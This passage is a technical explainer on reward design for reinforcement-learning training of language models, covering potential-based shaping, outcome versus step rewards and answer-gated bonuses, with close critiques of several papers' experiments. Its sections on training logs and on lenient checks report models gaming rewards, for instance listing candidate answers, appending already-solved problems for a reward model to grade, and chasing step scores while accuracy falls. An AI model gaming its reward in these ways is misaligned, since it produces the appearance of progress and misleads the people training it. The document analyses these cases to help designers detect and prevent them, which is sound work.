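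A product also weakens the incentive to get steps right when correct answers are rare. If a model gets the step right with probability p_s and, independently, the answer with probability p_y, its average reward under s·y is p_s × p_y. Raising p_s by 0.01 therefore raises the average reward by 0.01 × p_y. At p_y = 0.02, that is one-fiftieth of the increase under s + y. When every prompt has a response that passes both checks, the sum and the product have the same best policy, and the sum may work better early in training.

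The designer would like a reward that encourages progress and can't change what counts as best. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, does this. It assigns every state a number, its potential, and pays for changes in that number. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, x. A step that turns x into x′ earns an extra

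F = γ·Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the extra rewards over a rollout from x₀ to x_T are

[Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + [Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_{T−1})] = Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. If Φ is zero at the end of every rollout, only −Φ(x₀) remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

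Lecture slides on the paper by Klassen (2016) illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then nets +2 and a move back −1, so the bicycle can earn 1 point per round trip forever by shuttling between two places. If the bonus is instead a change in potential, the move back loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without any bonus. Individual moves in a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that telescoping prevents any policy from raising its total by looping.

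Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state x by the same amount, the potential Φ(x), so the best action stays best. This holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any bonus on transitions that isn't a difference of potentials can make some suboptimal policy look best.

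### Shaping the baker's problem

Let the potential be 0.5 once a rollout has reached 48, and zero at the start and end. The four kinds of rollout then receive the following rewards, where y is the ordinary reward.

| Rollout | Multiplication | Subtraction and answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution | +0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 1 |
| Late slip | +0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Lucky answer | 0 | +1 | 1 |
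| Early error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are exactly y, so a version of GRPO that uses only each rollout's total would train as if there were no shaping. Crediting each step with its own reward and all later ones changes the update for the subtraction but not for the multiplication, because later rewards cancel the multiplication's +0.5. The early reward helps most in methods that learn to predict future reward, because the multiplication receives it before those predictions are accurate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several classical algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential.

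The potential must be zero at the end. If a rollout that reached 48 keeps its potential of 0.5 when it finishes, the totals become 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which is the weighted sum y + 0.5·s. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this requirement for all tasks that end after finitely many steps. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the shaping terms for a response add up to a reward model's score of the finished reasoning. That score varies between responses, so it acts as a final bonus, and the 1999 theorem alone doesn't guarantee that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged.

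Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it may, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes. The two positions are compatible, because the sum still telescopes if each state's potential is the same when the rollout enters and leaves it. A designer can ensure this by updating the potential only between batches.

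Systems for language models usually reward changes in a score without having the theorem's full guarantee. *TACO* (2026) probes the model for an answer before and after a tool call and rewards the call by the change in correctness. The paper calls the theorem a soundness argument because the signal is applied to whole rollouts under GRPO's normalisation and the probe only approximates a state's value. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses an ideal potential only as a guide to what step credit should look like. *ViStep-RL* also has a change-in-progress reward, which is the difference in a score based on a graph of prerequisites.

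Even an exact guarantee covers only the best policy, not the speed of learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by drawing exploration away from productive states. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward, such as y giving clean and lucky solutions the same total. To rank the clean solution higher, a designer has to put the condition in the base reward, for instance by using s·y, and can then add the same potential to encourage progress towards it.

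### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value of a state, meaning the reward a good policy would earn from there. A practical substitute is the success rate of some existing policy μ, estimated by sampling continuations. The step reward is then the advantage of the step under μ, which is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that maximising the total advantage yields the same best policy as maximising the original reward, whichever policy μ is.

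They also proved that using only the success rate after the step, which labelling methods such as Math-Shepherd estimate, can lead to a bad policy. Suppose there are two ways to set up a problem. After the first, every continuation succeeds 60% of the time. After the second, μ succeeds only 10% of the time, but one continuation always succeeds. If μ chooses each setup half the time, its success rate at the start is 35%.

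| Choice | True success | Sum of success rates after each step | Sum of changes in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setup, any continuation | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Second setup, best continuation | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

Adding the success rates favours the first setup because it counts a position with a high success rate again at every step. Adding the changes in success rate ranks the two choices correctly, because the intermediate terms cancel and leave the true success rate minus 0.35.

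### What outcome-only feedback costs

Step rewards might also be worth having simply because they carry more information. Jia and colleagues' main theorem limits how much this can matter. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts of H steps, each labelled only with its total reward. Their method finds a step-reward function whose sums match the totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and runs an ordinary algorithm on the result. The error this adds is at most of order

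H^1.5 × √(C · log|R| / n)

where n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures coverage. So outcome supervision is no harder statistically than step supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data this bound calls for by eight, whereas an exponential cost would square it.

The result assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards and that the true step-reward function is among the candidates. It also requires a modest C, which is the largest ratio between how often a policy of interest takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the actions in the data were chosen at random, and the best policy always takes the first option. If the state records only the step number, C is 2. But in text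 generation the state includes everything written so far, so the data contain the best policy's last state and action only once in 2²⁰ attempts, and C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on preferences token by token. Their theorem suits robots and games with compact states better than it suits chains of reasoning.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) proved that even with good coverage, learning from totals takes at least on the order of H⁴ attempts when each of the H step rewards is between 0 and 1. The known lower bound is of order H³ when the learner sees every step reward. Their hard case is a simple chain with two actions per step, so the extra factor of H comes purely from compressing H rewards into one number.

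Learning takes far more attempts when the outcome is a product. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt succeeds only when every step does, a learner that sees only outcomes may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with C no larger than 2. For example, random attempts open a combination lock with 20 two-way switches about once in a million tries, and each failure rules out only one combination. If a light beside each switch showed whether it was set correctly, one attempt would reveal the whole combination. A reward that multiplies many step checks into one number discards these separate results. A designer who needs the product to state the goal can still give the learner the result of each step, through a potential or credit for each step.

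Outcome feedback can require exponentially many episodes even when the horizon is short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. They found outcome feedback nearly equivalent to step feedback, up to about a factor of H, when some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies under consideration. But they also constructed a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on d unknown parameters, in which step feedback needs about d² episodes and outcome feedback needs exponentially many in d.

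*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model that is closer to language models. It writes N tokens, choosing each from k options, and each prompt has one correct response. If the base model already produces that response with probability α, outcome rewards work, and the training needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, training with outcome rewards may require on the order of k^N reward queries. A checker that confirms after each token whether the response is still correct reduces this to about N × k. For ten tokens with ten options each, that is one hundred queries instead of ten billion, ignoring factors common to both. In the paper's synthetic experiment, prompts that the base model had almost no chance of answering correctly improved with step rewards but stayed at zero with outcome rewards. The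 paper's checker is stronger than any available for free-form reasoning, where many solutions can be correct and a sound opening doesn't have to match a reference.

These results all indicate that outcome rewards can be enough where successes already occur in the data or the model's samples. Step rewards and easier problems are two ways to extend that range. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained with only outcome rewards to follow paths through a graph. If enough of the training problems need only a few steps, the transformer learns a general procedure that also works on longer paths. If such problems become vanishingly rare, learning becomes infeasible. Experiments with language models on mathematics supported the finding. When nearly all the sampled answers in each group are wrong,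 a designer can therefore first try adding easier problems, which doesn't require a step checker.

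## Paying for good steps only when the final answer is right

Designers use an answer-gated step reward to stop a model from collecting step rewards while its answers get worse. Verma (2026) describes a run without this gate in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts: the word overlap between its answer and the true one (F1), a bonus for grounding (retrieved passages supporting the answer), and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls. At step 500 the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302 its responses reached the length limit and training collapsed.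 Training collapsed again after Verma doubled the limit, which rules out truncation as the root cause but doesn't by itself show that the weighted sum caused the collapse.

Verma's remedy multiplies the four behavioural parts, B, by a factor that grows with the F1 score, F:

r = F + F · B / (1 + e^(−F))

The behavioural parts get 0% of their weight at F = 0, 31% at F = 0.5, and 73% at F = 1. Verma reports that the model then stopped gaining reward by getting worse. But the same factor also cancels the penalties at F = 0, so a completely wrong answer after ten redundant searches scores the same as one after a single search. A designer who wants to discourage waste in failed attempts should apply the penalties without this factor.

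A designer can also keep partial credit for failed attempts and penalise the abuse directly. For a calculus problem whose answer is 117, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives most wrong answers a process score, but deducts 0.3 if the model keeps repeating steps without reaching 117. The deduction is there because models often repeat early steps that are known to earn credit. This kind of penalty works only against tricks that the designer has foreseen and the checker can recognise. Gating credit on a correct final answer avoids having to list tricks, but requires a reliable way to check the answer.

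### Three conditions switched together

In their interleaved-reasoning study, Xie and colleagues compared step rewards that always apply with conditional ones. They trained models that state intermediate answers as they reason, using logic puzzles about who is lying and questions that require several facts, because both come with known intermediate answers. In the conditional versions, a model gets the step reward only if the format is valid, the final answer is right, and batch accuracy has not fallen by 0.05 or more.

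The table gives the share of questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly. The average covers five test sets, including the three shown: the logic puzzles, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the hardest problems in MATH.

| Step reward | Average | Logic puzzles | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| Always applied | 0.392 | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.293 |
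| Conditional, equal shares | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.465 | 0.298 |
| Conditional, all or none | 0.489 | 0.513 | 0.475 | 0.308 |
| Conditional, early steps favoured | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.489 | 0.313 |

The test sets have about 200 to 300 questions each, so the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two of these averages a standard error of about 2 points. The 2.4-point drop with the always-applied bonus is therefore weak evidence of harm. The conditional versions scored 8.6 to 10.9 points higher than the always-applied bonus, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

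It is much harder to tell which condition produced the lead, because Xie and colleagues used all three together. The format condition probably mattered least, since the models learned the format early in training. The effects of the other two conditions, on the final answer and on batch accuracy, are difficult to separate. The models received the bonus mostly early in training. The condition on batch accuracy probably caused the later decline, because a model meets the condition on the final answer more often as it improves. The bonus was therefore both restricted to right answers and concentrated early in training. An unconditional bonus that faded on the same schedule might have produced part of the gain.

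The size of the bonus may also have differed between versions. The appendix sets the total bonus at 0.5 in the conditional versions but doesn't say how large it is in the always-applied version or how it is split. The general formula in the main text counts correct intermediate answers. If the always-applied version followed that formula, a response to a problem with three intermediate answers could earn a bonus of 3 instead of 0.5, close to the 3.5-point difference between a right and a wrong final answer before scaling. The experiment would then have compared a large unconditional bonus with a small conditional one.

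The improvement was also uneven. Logic puzzles and GPQA account for more than four fifths of the best version's gain over training without a step reward. On GPQA, the model went from 61 to 97 correct answers out of 198, although its training contained no science questions. That brought it within about six points of the 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, a result surprising enough to need replication.

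On MATH, the method did not beat ordinary training at 1.5 billion parameters with PPO. The ordinary model, which thought first and answered once, solved 64 of 198 problems, and the best conditional version solved 62. The ordinary model also led with GRPO, by 74 to 64, but trailed by 55 to 69 with REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, has no value network. At 7 billion parameters with PPO, the conditional version led by 145 to 141. Xie and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest test score for each method, which inflates all the results and favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

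Another experiment suggests that the effect of the conditional bonus also depends on when the model gives its intermediate answers. The bonus raised the average score on four test sets from 0.346 to 0.449 when the model gave them during its reasoning, but only from 0.317 to 0.331 when it gave them after it had finished. Reasoning can build only on answers that come before it, so the bonus might do little for steps that restate finished work.

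### Removing only the gate

A more direct test keeps the step reward and changes nothing but its condition. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, ran one on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes programs. Their reward is

r = f + y + y·q

where f is 1 for a valid format, y is 1 if the program passes every test, and q is a reward model's score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. In one alternative, the share of tests passed replaced y in the last term, which makes a soft gate. In another, q was simply added. Over the first 500 training steps, the hard gate gave the best results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and simple addition the worst. Under addition, q rose to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated. Under the hard gate it grew slowly and stayed moderate.

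All three versions can give the reasoning at most 1 point, so this comparison is better evidence about the condition than the comparison with intermediate answers. It doesn't show that every weighted sum would fail. At a weight of 1, a failing program with a reasoning score of q = 1 earns 2 points. The reward model of Fan and colleagues gave one example of sound reasoning a score of only 0.22, so a passing program with that reasoning earns 2.22. A difference this small strongly encourages optimizing for the reasoning score. A weight of 0.2 would widen the difference to about 0.84, but the paper doesn't test such a weight. Its main result, an average of 58.5% across coding benchmarks against 54.9% for outcome-only GRPO, measures the combined effect of the step reward and the condition.

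Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, tested the same three options on mathematical proofs. Each of their 151 problems has three parts that build on one another, and the last part usually asks for a proof. During training, the prompt includes solutions to the first two parts as hints. A language model, o3-mini, compares each response with a reference solution and returns a correctness verdict c of 0 or 1 and a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward is

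r = c · [0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4)]

A wrong response earns 0. A correct one earns 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for a process score of 1, 2 or 3, and 1.0 for anything higher. (The paper gives the range as 0.6 to 1.0, but a score of at least 1 always adds 0.1.)

The training set took 105 problems, which left 46 for testing. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model match whole numbers of problems:

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved | Wrong answers with process score of 3 or more |
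|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 of 46 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 of 46 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 of 46 | 34.2% |

The gate changed the number of problems solved by only three, which is about as much as results ordinarily vary between runs. With different random seeds, the same model trained without hints solved 11, 15 and 16 of the 46 problems.

Tu and colleagues sampled only two rollouts per problem, which gives another way to estimate the noise. With two rollouts, standard GRPO gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. Changing the weight on correctness should therefore have no effect under the hard gate, because a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at any of the weights they tried, and the process score alone ranks two right answers. But accuracy fell from 45.65% at a weight of 0.6 to 42.75% at 0.5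 and 42.03% at 0.7. If their GRPO was standard, those drops of 2.90 and 3.62 points are noise, and they are not much smaller than the 4.35-point difference between the hard and soft gates.

Using groups of two also limits what the ablation can test. The judge's instructions cap the process score of a wrong answer at 3. If the ungated version kept the same weights, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3, well below any right one. Removing the gate would then change the update only when both rollouts are wrong. The rollout with the better process score would get +1 instead of 0, and a soft gate that scales the score down would give it the same +1. The soft and ungated versions would therefore train identically, and the one-problem difference between their results would be due to chance.

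The gated model must have written at least one plausible wrong proof, even though the last column, which looks like direct evidence of reward hacking, shows 0% for it. Its average process score over all test responses was 3.89. If all 25 wrong answers had scored 2 or less, the average could not have exceeded 3.37, even with a perfect 5 for every right answer. The column may instead count wrong answers that earned reward for a high score, which a hard gate makes zero by definition.

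Both c and p also come from the same judge, o3-mini. If it mistakes a wrong proof for a correct one, the gate opens and the proof probably gets a good process score too. Fan and colleagues instead run the program to decide whether the gate opens. Two of the H²R researchers checked 20 randomly chosen responses without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with its verdict on 19. That is reassuring, but an error rate of one in twenty would mean about two wrong verdicts on the 46 test problems, and the results for the hard and soft gates differ by about that much.

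The large gains in the H²R paper came from the hints. When Tu and colleagues kept the gated reward but gave each problem hints from an unrelated one, their models solved at most one problem more or fewer than models trained without hints.

*StructReward* by Li and colleagues has a similar gate but no test of it. Its full reward is

r = 0.10·f + 0.25·y + 0.75·y·m·(1 + 0.15·k)

Here m is the share of the model's steps that match a reference solution, and k is 1 if the last step agrees with the stated answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, so a wrong answer always earns less, however many of its steps match. In the ablation, removing either of two kinds of auxiliary training data lowers the average on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 63.0% or 63.5%. These experiments don't isolate the gate's effect, because every trained version keeps the gate and the main results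 compare the models, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters, with their starting points and not with outcome-only training.

A paper's description of its method can suggest a gate that the formula does not contain. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that final success should gate the credit for intermediate actions, but its method adds an advantage for the whole attempt to a separate advantage for each action. A good enough action in a failed attempt can therefore still become more likely, which a strict gate would prevent.

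### What the gate costs

Under an answer gate, solutions to the baker problem that multiply correctly but slip late are still penalised as heavily as those that go wrong early. The gate discards the most credit for correct steps on hard problems, where few correct steps lead to a right answer and groups with only wrong answers give no signal. Designs such as *SCOPE-RL* accept this loss deliberately. The bonus therefore mostly improves reasoning on problems the model can already solve.

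Fan and colleagues point out that the bonus can still rank the rollouts on those problems when every answer in a group is right. But then there is no difference in outcome reward to offset errors in the step check. If half of an all-right group scores 0.20 for reasoning and half scores 0.22, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the 0.02 difference into advantages of −1 and +1. These are the same advantages that wrong and right answers get under the outcome reward when a group is evenly divided between them.

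A checker that compares steps with a single reference can thus penalise a valid solution. Suppose the reference for the baker's problem has the results 48 and 28. In another solution, the 20 rolls are two full trays and 4 more, so 4 trays remain, which hold 32 rolls, and 32 − 4 = 28. Its results are 4, 32 and 28, and only the last matches. Under the reward of Li and colleagues, this solution earns 0.64 and the reference solution earns 1.21. In a group divided evenly between the two methods, training would push the model away from the second method, even though it is correct. The gate can't prevent this, because both final answers are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives may receive incomplete credit.

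The gate also does not stop a model from exploiting the step check within correct solutions. Xie and colleagues first tried a lenient check that accepted an intermediate answer if the true value appeared anywhere in it. Models learned to list candidates, such as 41, 42 and 43, so that one would match. A model can do this and still finish with the right answer, so the check itself has to be stricter, and Xie and colleagues switched to exact matching.

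### How step-bonus chasing shows in training logs

The total reward is the least useful curve for spotting the problem, because it rises whether the model improves or exploits the reward. In the run that Verma describes, held-out accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, about 300 steps before the collapse. Regular tests on held-out problems, scored only on the final answer, would have revealed the drop while the training reward still looked good.

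Logging each reward component separately shows where an increase comes from. An early rise in the step score can be harmless. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, the step reward improved first and task success followed. The warning sign is a step score that nears its maximum while answers stop improving, which happened within 50 steps when Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score without a gate.

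The average step score of wrong rollouts is worth recording too, even when a gate keeps those scores out of the reward. If the average rises while accuracy stays flat, the model may be learning to write convincing steps that lead to wrong answers, or it may be really improving but still making a mistake at the end, as three of the baker's rollouts do. Someone has to read a sample of high-scoring wrong rollouts to tell which.

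Reading the models' outputs can reveal tricks that training curves can't identify. In *ScalePRM*, models appended unrelated problems that they had already solved, and the reward model graded those instead of the actual task. Training rewards reached the maximum while test accuracy was close to zero. Rewarding steps only when the final answer was right would not have helped if the same reward model had also judged the answer. A rule that checked the answer against a known solution to the actual problem would have caught the trick.

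Changes in the shape of responses are another sign that training is going wrong. The number of steps, the length of each step and the share of repeated steps are all easy to record. In *Stop Summation*, one way of computing the baseline penalised responses with more steps, and the model ended up writing a single, very long step. Reward can also fall when training goes wrong. In one run from the same paper, which doubled the process rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, reward and accuracy both fell sharply at training step 365.

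When the bonus requires a correct final answer, the share of rollouts that earn it can also be misleading, because it can rise with accuracy even if the reasoning behind right answers is no sounder. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while half of the right answers pass the step check throughout. The share of rollouts that earn the bonus then rises from 20% to 30%. It is better to track the share of right answers that pass the step check, which stays at 50% in this example.

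## Giving credit for good steps in failed attempts

An answer gate discards the correct steps in failed attempts, so some designers reverse the condition and use step scores on those attempts instead. On hard problems, failed attempts make up most of the training data. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a collection of about 17,000 harder competition problems. A pass of GRPO lowered the DAPO-MATH share only to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better, with its share falling from 79.2% to 77.5% after GRPO.

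### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

Their method, VeriGate, runs ordinary GRPO on groups of eight solutions and calls a process reward model only when all eight are wrong. That model gives each step a score r. Step j of solution i then receives credit for its own score and for those of all later steps in the same solution:

c_ij = r_ij + r_i(j+1) + … + r_iS

where S is the number of steps in that solution. Every token in the step gets the advantage (c_ij − mean) / σ, with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps of all solutions in the group. The sum is there because a step that looks good by itself may lead nowhere.

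Suppose four attempts at the baker's problem all give wrong answers, one because of a late slip and three because of early errors. A correct step scores c = 1 and any other step scores c = 0. Only the multiplication in the late-slip attempt scores 1, so the eight steps have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. After normalization, that multiplication gets +2.65 and every other step gets −0.38, including the bad subtraction that follows it. A step bonus added to the whole attempt would have raised the probability of that subtraction too.

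Summing step scores can favour long solutions when the scores are generous. Suppose the process reward model gives every step 0.5, and one solution has two steps while another has six. All eight steps are equally good, but the first step has c = 3 in the long solution and c = 1 in the short one. After normalisation these become +1.73 and −0.58, so training favours the openings of long solutions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if all the values of c are shifted or scaled together, and present this as protection against reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover a constant added to each step score, because the constant is added more times in a long solution. *DeepSeekMath* avoids the problem by normalising the step scores before summing them.

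### Separating the gate from the summing

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. A small test set with a low starting score can dominate such an average. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30 but counts as a gain of 50%. The average score over six mathematics test sets rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and by 1.6 points for the larger one.

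The experiments on the smaller model help show what each part of the method contributes. In the table, a "whole-solution score" is the product of all the step scores in an attempt.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Whole-solution score, no answer reward | 10.0% |
| Whole-solution score, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
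| Credit per step, summed, no answer reward | 21.7% |
| Credit per step, not summed, only in all-wrong groups | 25.3% |
| Credit per step, summed, only in all-wrong groups (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points from the choice of test questions alone. Using the step model only on groups where every attempt was wrong added 16.7 points with the whole-solution score and 6.1 with summed step credit, both well beyond that error. The 2.5-point gain from summing is suggestive. The lead over Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops two of GRPO's normalisations and uses no step scores, is 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

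The versions without a gate also have no answer reward, so the large differences show that a process reward model is a poor replacement for checking answers, but they don't show that a gate beats a weighted sum. A separate experiment mixed the two signals by adding λ·y to the score of every step, for λ between 0 and 1, and found no consistent benefit from a larger λ. But if the method then sums over later steps as before, a wrong solution with eight perfectly scored steps gets 8 at its first step, while a right solution with three such steps gets at most 6. A larger answer reward, given once, would have been a stronger baseline.

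Results on hard problems alone give less support to the details of VeriGate's design. When the training set contained only the 2,969 MATH problems that the model still failed after a pass of GRPO, ordinary GRPO averaged 14.9% on the six test sets, the whole-solution score 23.4% and VeriGate 24.7%. The whole-solution score nearly matched VeriGate here, although it had failed badly as a replacement for the answer reward on the full training set. It seems to be harmful mainly when it replaces an answer reward that already works.

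Neither method taught the model to solve those hard training problems, though. Accuracy on them stayed close to zero throughout, so the better test scores must have come from improvements on easier material. The reward model's scores were also unreliable. In another check, models trained with the whole-solution score and with VeriGate both answered correctly less than 2% of the time. The reward model used in training gave the first an average of 0.51 and the second 0.20, but a different one, Math-Shepherd, gave them 0.03 and 0.14, so training on the whole-solution score had mostly taught the model to get high scores from one particular reward model.

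### Step credit before success, quality credit after it

A training run can use both conditions in turn. *SCOPE-RL* first gives step credit on problems the model usually fails, then switches to the answer-gated quality reward described earlier.

Before the first stage, a teacher model that has the answer breaks each problem into a chain of three or four sub-questions with checkable answers. During training, the model attempts the original problem eight times. If fewer than half the answers are right, the method throws those attempts away and samples eight more from a prompt that lists the sub-questions, without their answers, ahead of the main one. If there are m sub-questions and the model gets the first k right before making a mistake, the reward is

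R = ½ · k/m + ½ · y (if k = m)

and just the first term otherwise. The baker's problem has one sub-question, how many rolls there were at the start. A late slip therefore earns 0.5, a clean solution 1, and a lucky answer nothing. An exact comparison with the teacher's answers decides each case, so no trained reward model can be fooled.

In the second stage, the model returns to the original problems. The reward for a correct answer is the share of its steps that a language model judges useful, reduced for redundant or faulty steps and for length. A solution with eight useful and two redundant steps gets about 0.35, and one with ten useful and ten redundant steps gets about 0.18.

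The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,400 problems from each of two collections. Accuracy is an average over GPQA, MATH and two years of the AIME.

| | DAPO-Math: accuracy | DAPO-Math: tokens per answer | Big-Math: accuracy | Big-Math: tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| After the first stage | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
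| After both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

Most of the accuracy came from the first stage. On DAPO-Math, the second stage raised the average score by 0.5 points, less than solving one more AIME problem would, but it made answers 16% shorter. It may also have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Given 128 attempts at each of 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, the first-stage model solved 14 and the final model solved 12.

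Including sub-questions in the prompt explains little of the first stage's gain. With the same prompts and a reward for the final answer only, accuracy was 57.6%. Rewarding each correct sub-answer separately raised it to 60.2%, and rewarding sub-answers only up to the first mistake raised it to 65.9%. The comparison with GRPO still somewhat favors *SCOPE-RL*. Both had the same number of parameter updates, but *SCOPE-RL* samples sixteen attempts instead of eight for every problem it reroutes, and it uses a teacher with access to the answer.

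The success rate below which problems receive step credit also mattered. On Big-Math, raising this threshold from 50% to 75% cut accuracy from 62.4% to 54.2%, barely above GRPO. Lowering it to 25% gave 59.2%. Adding sub-questions to every DAPO-Math problem gave 58.5%. When the model can often solve a problem, the answer reward already provides a signal, and practice with sub-questions replaces practice on the prompts used in tests. Using both stages' rewards together from the start gave 61.0%, which supports training on them in sequence.

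### Counting progress towards a reference solution

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use the same reward rule for failed and successful attempts. They extract a list of n intermediate results from a reference solution, with the final answer last, and split each attempt into segments. A segment earns one point for each new result it reaches. An attempt that reaches the final answer gets all n points, including those for results it skipped.

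The baker's reference solution has two results worth one point each, 48 and 28. A clean solution and a lucky answer both earn 2 points, a late slip earns 1 and an early error earns 0. In the general formula, this is a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1, so the step adds to the total only when the answer is wrong, the reverse of an answer-gated step reward. The rule for skipped results also gives full credit to correct solutions that use unusual methods. For example, a solver who counts the four trays left over and subtracts 4 from 32 never writes 48. Without the rule, that solution would earn 1 point, the same as a late slip.

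A wrong attempt can't earn more than n − 1 points, so it never outranks a right one in the same group. But a policy that never answers correctly can still average more points than one that sometimes does. Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same best policies as the outcome reward if some policy reaches the answer with certainty. Such a policy earns n every time, and any policy that sometimes fails averages less. Suppose instead that n = 10 and a token limit prevents any policy from always succeeding. One policy answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise reaches no results, so it averages 6 points. Another always reaches eight results but never finishes, so it earns 8 points and ranks higher under the new reward, even though it never answers a problem.

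Potential-based shaping would keep the original ranking even here, because it subtracts the partial credit when an attempt ends. Under progressive point matching, failed attempts keep their partial credit, so attempts in an all-wrong group can have different totals, and the guarantee holds only if the answer is reachable.

Crediting good steps in failed attempts should help more on longer tasks. Fu and colleagues analyse a task with n sub-problems, each solved with probability p once its prerequisites hold. With outcome rewards, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks as p^(n/2). At p = 0.8, going from 20 sub-problems to 40 cuts the ratio about ninefold, and restoring it by averaging takes some 87 times as many attempts. With credit for each segment, the ratio stays constant as n grows if every sub-problem depends on the one before, and increases if the sub-problems are independent.

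Their tests on synthetic arithmetic problems fit this pattern. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems of three lengths, measured by the number of relations between the given facts and the answer. The table shows success rates.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge rates logical consistency | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
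| Points, one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At length 8, where the model often succeeds, crediting segments did slightly worse than rewarding answers alone. At length 16, it did five times better. The second row is relevant to choosing a checker. Its reward also relies on a Gemini model, but uses it to judge whether the reasoning is logically consistent instead of which reference results the attempt has reached. This reward did worse than rewarding the final answer alone at every length.

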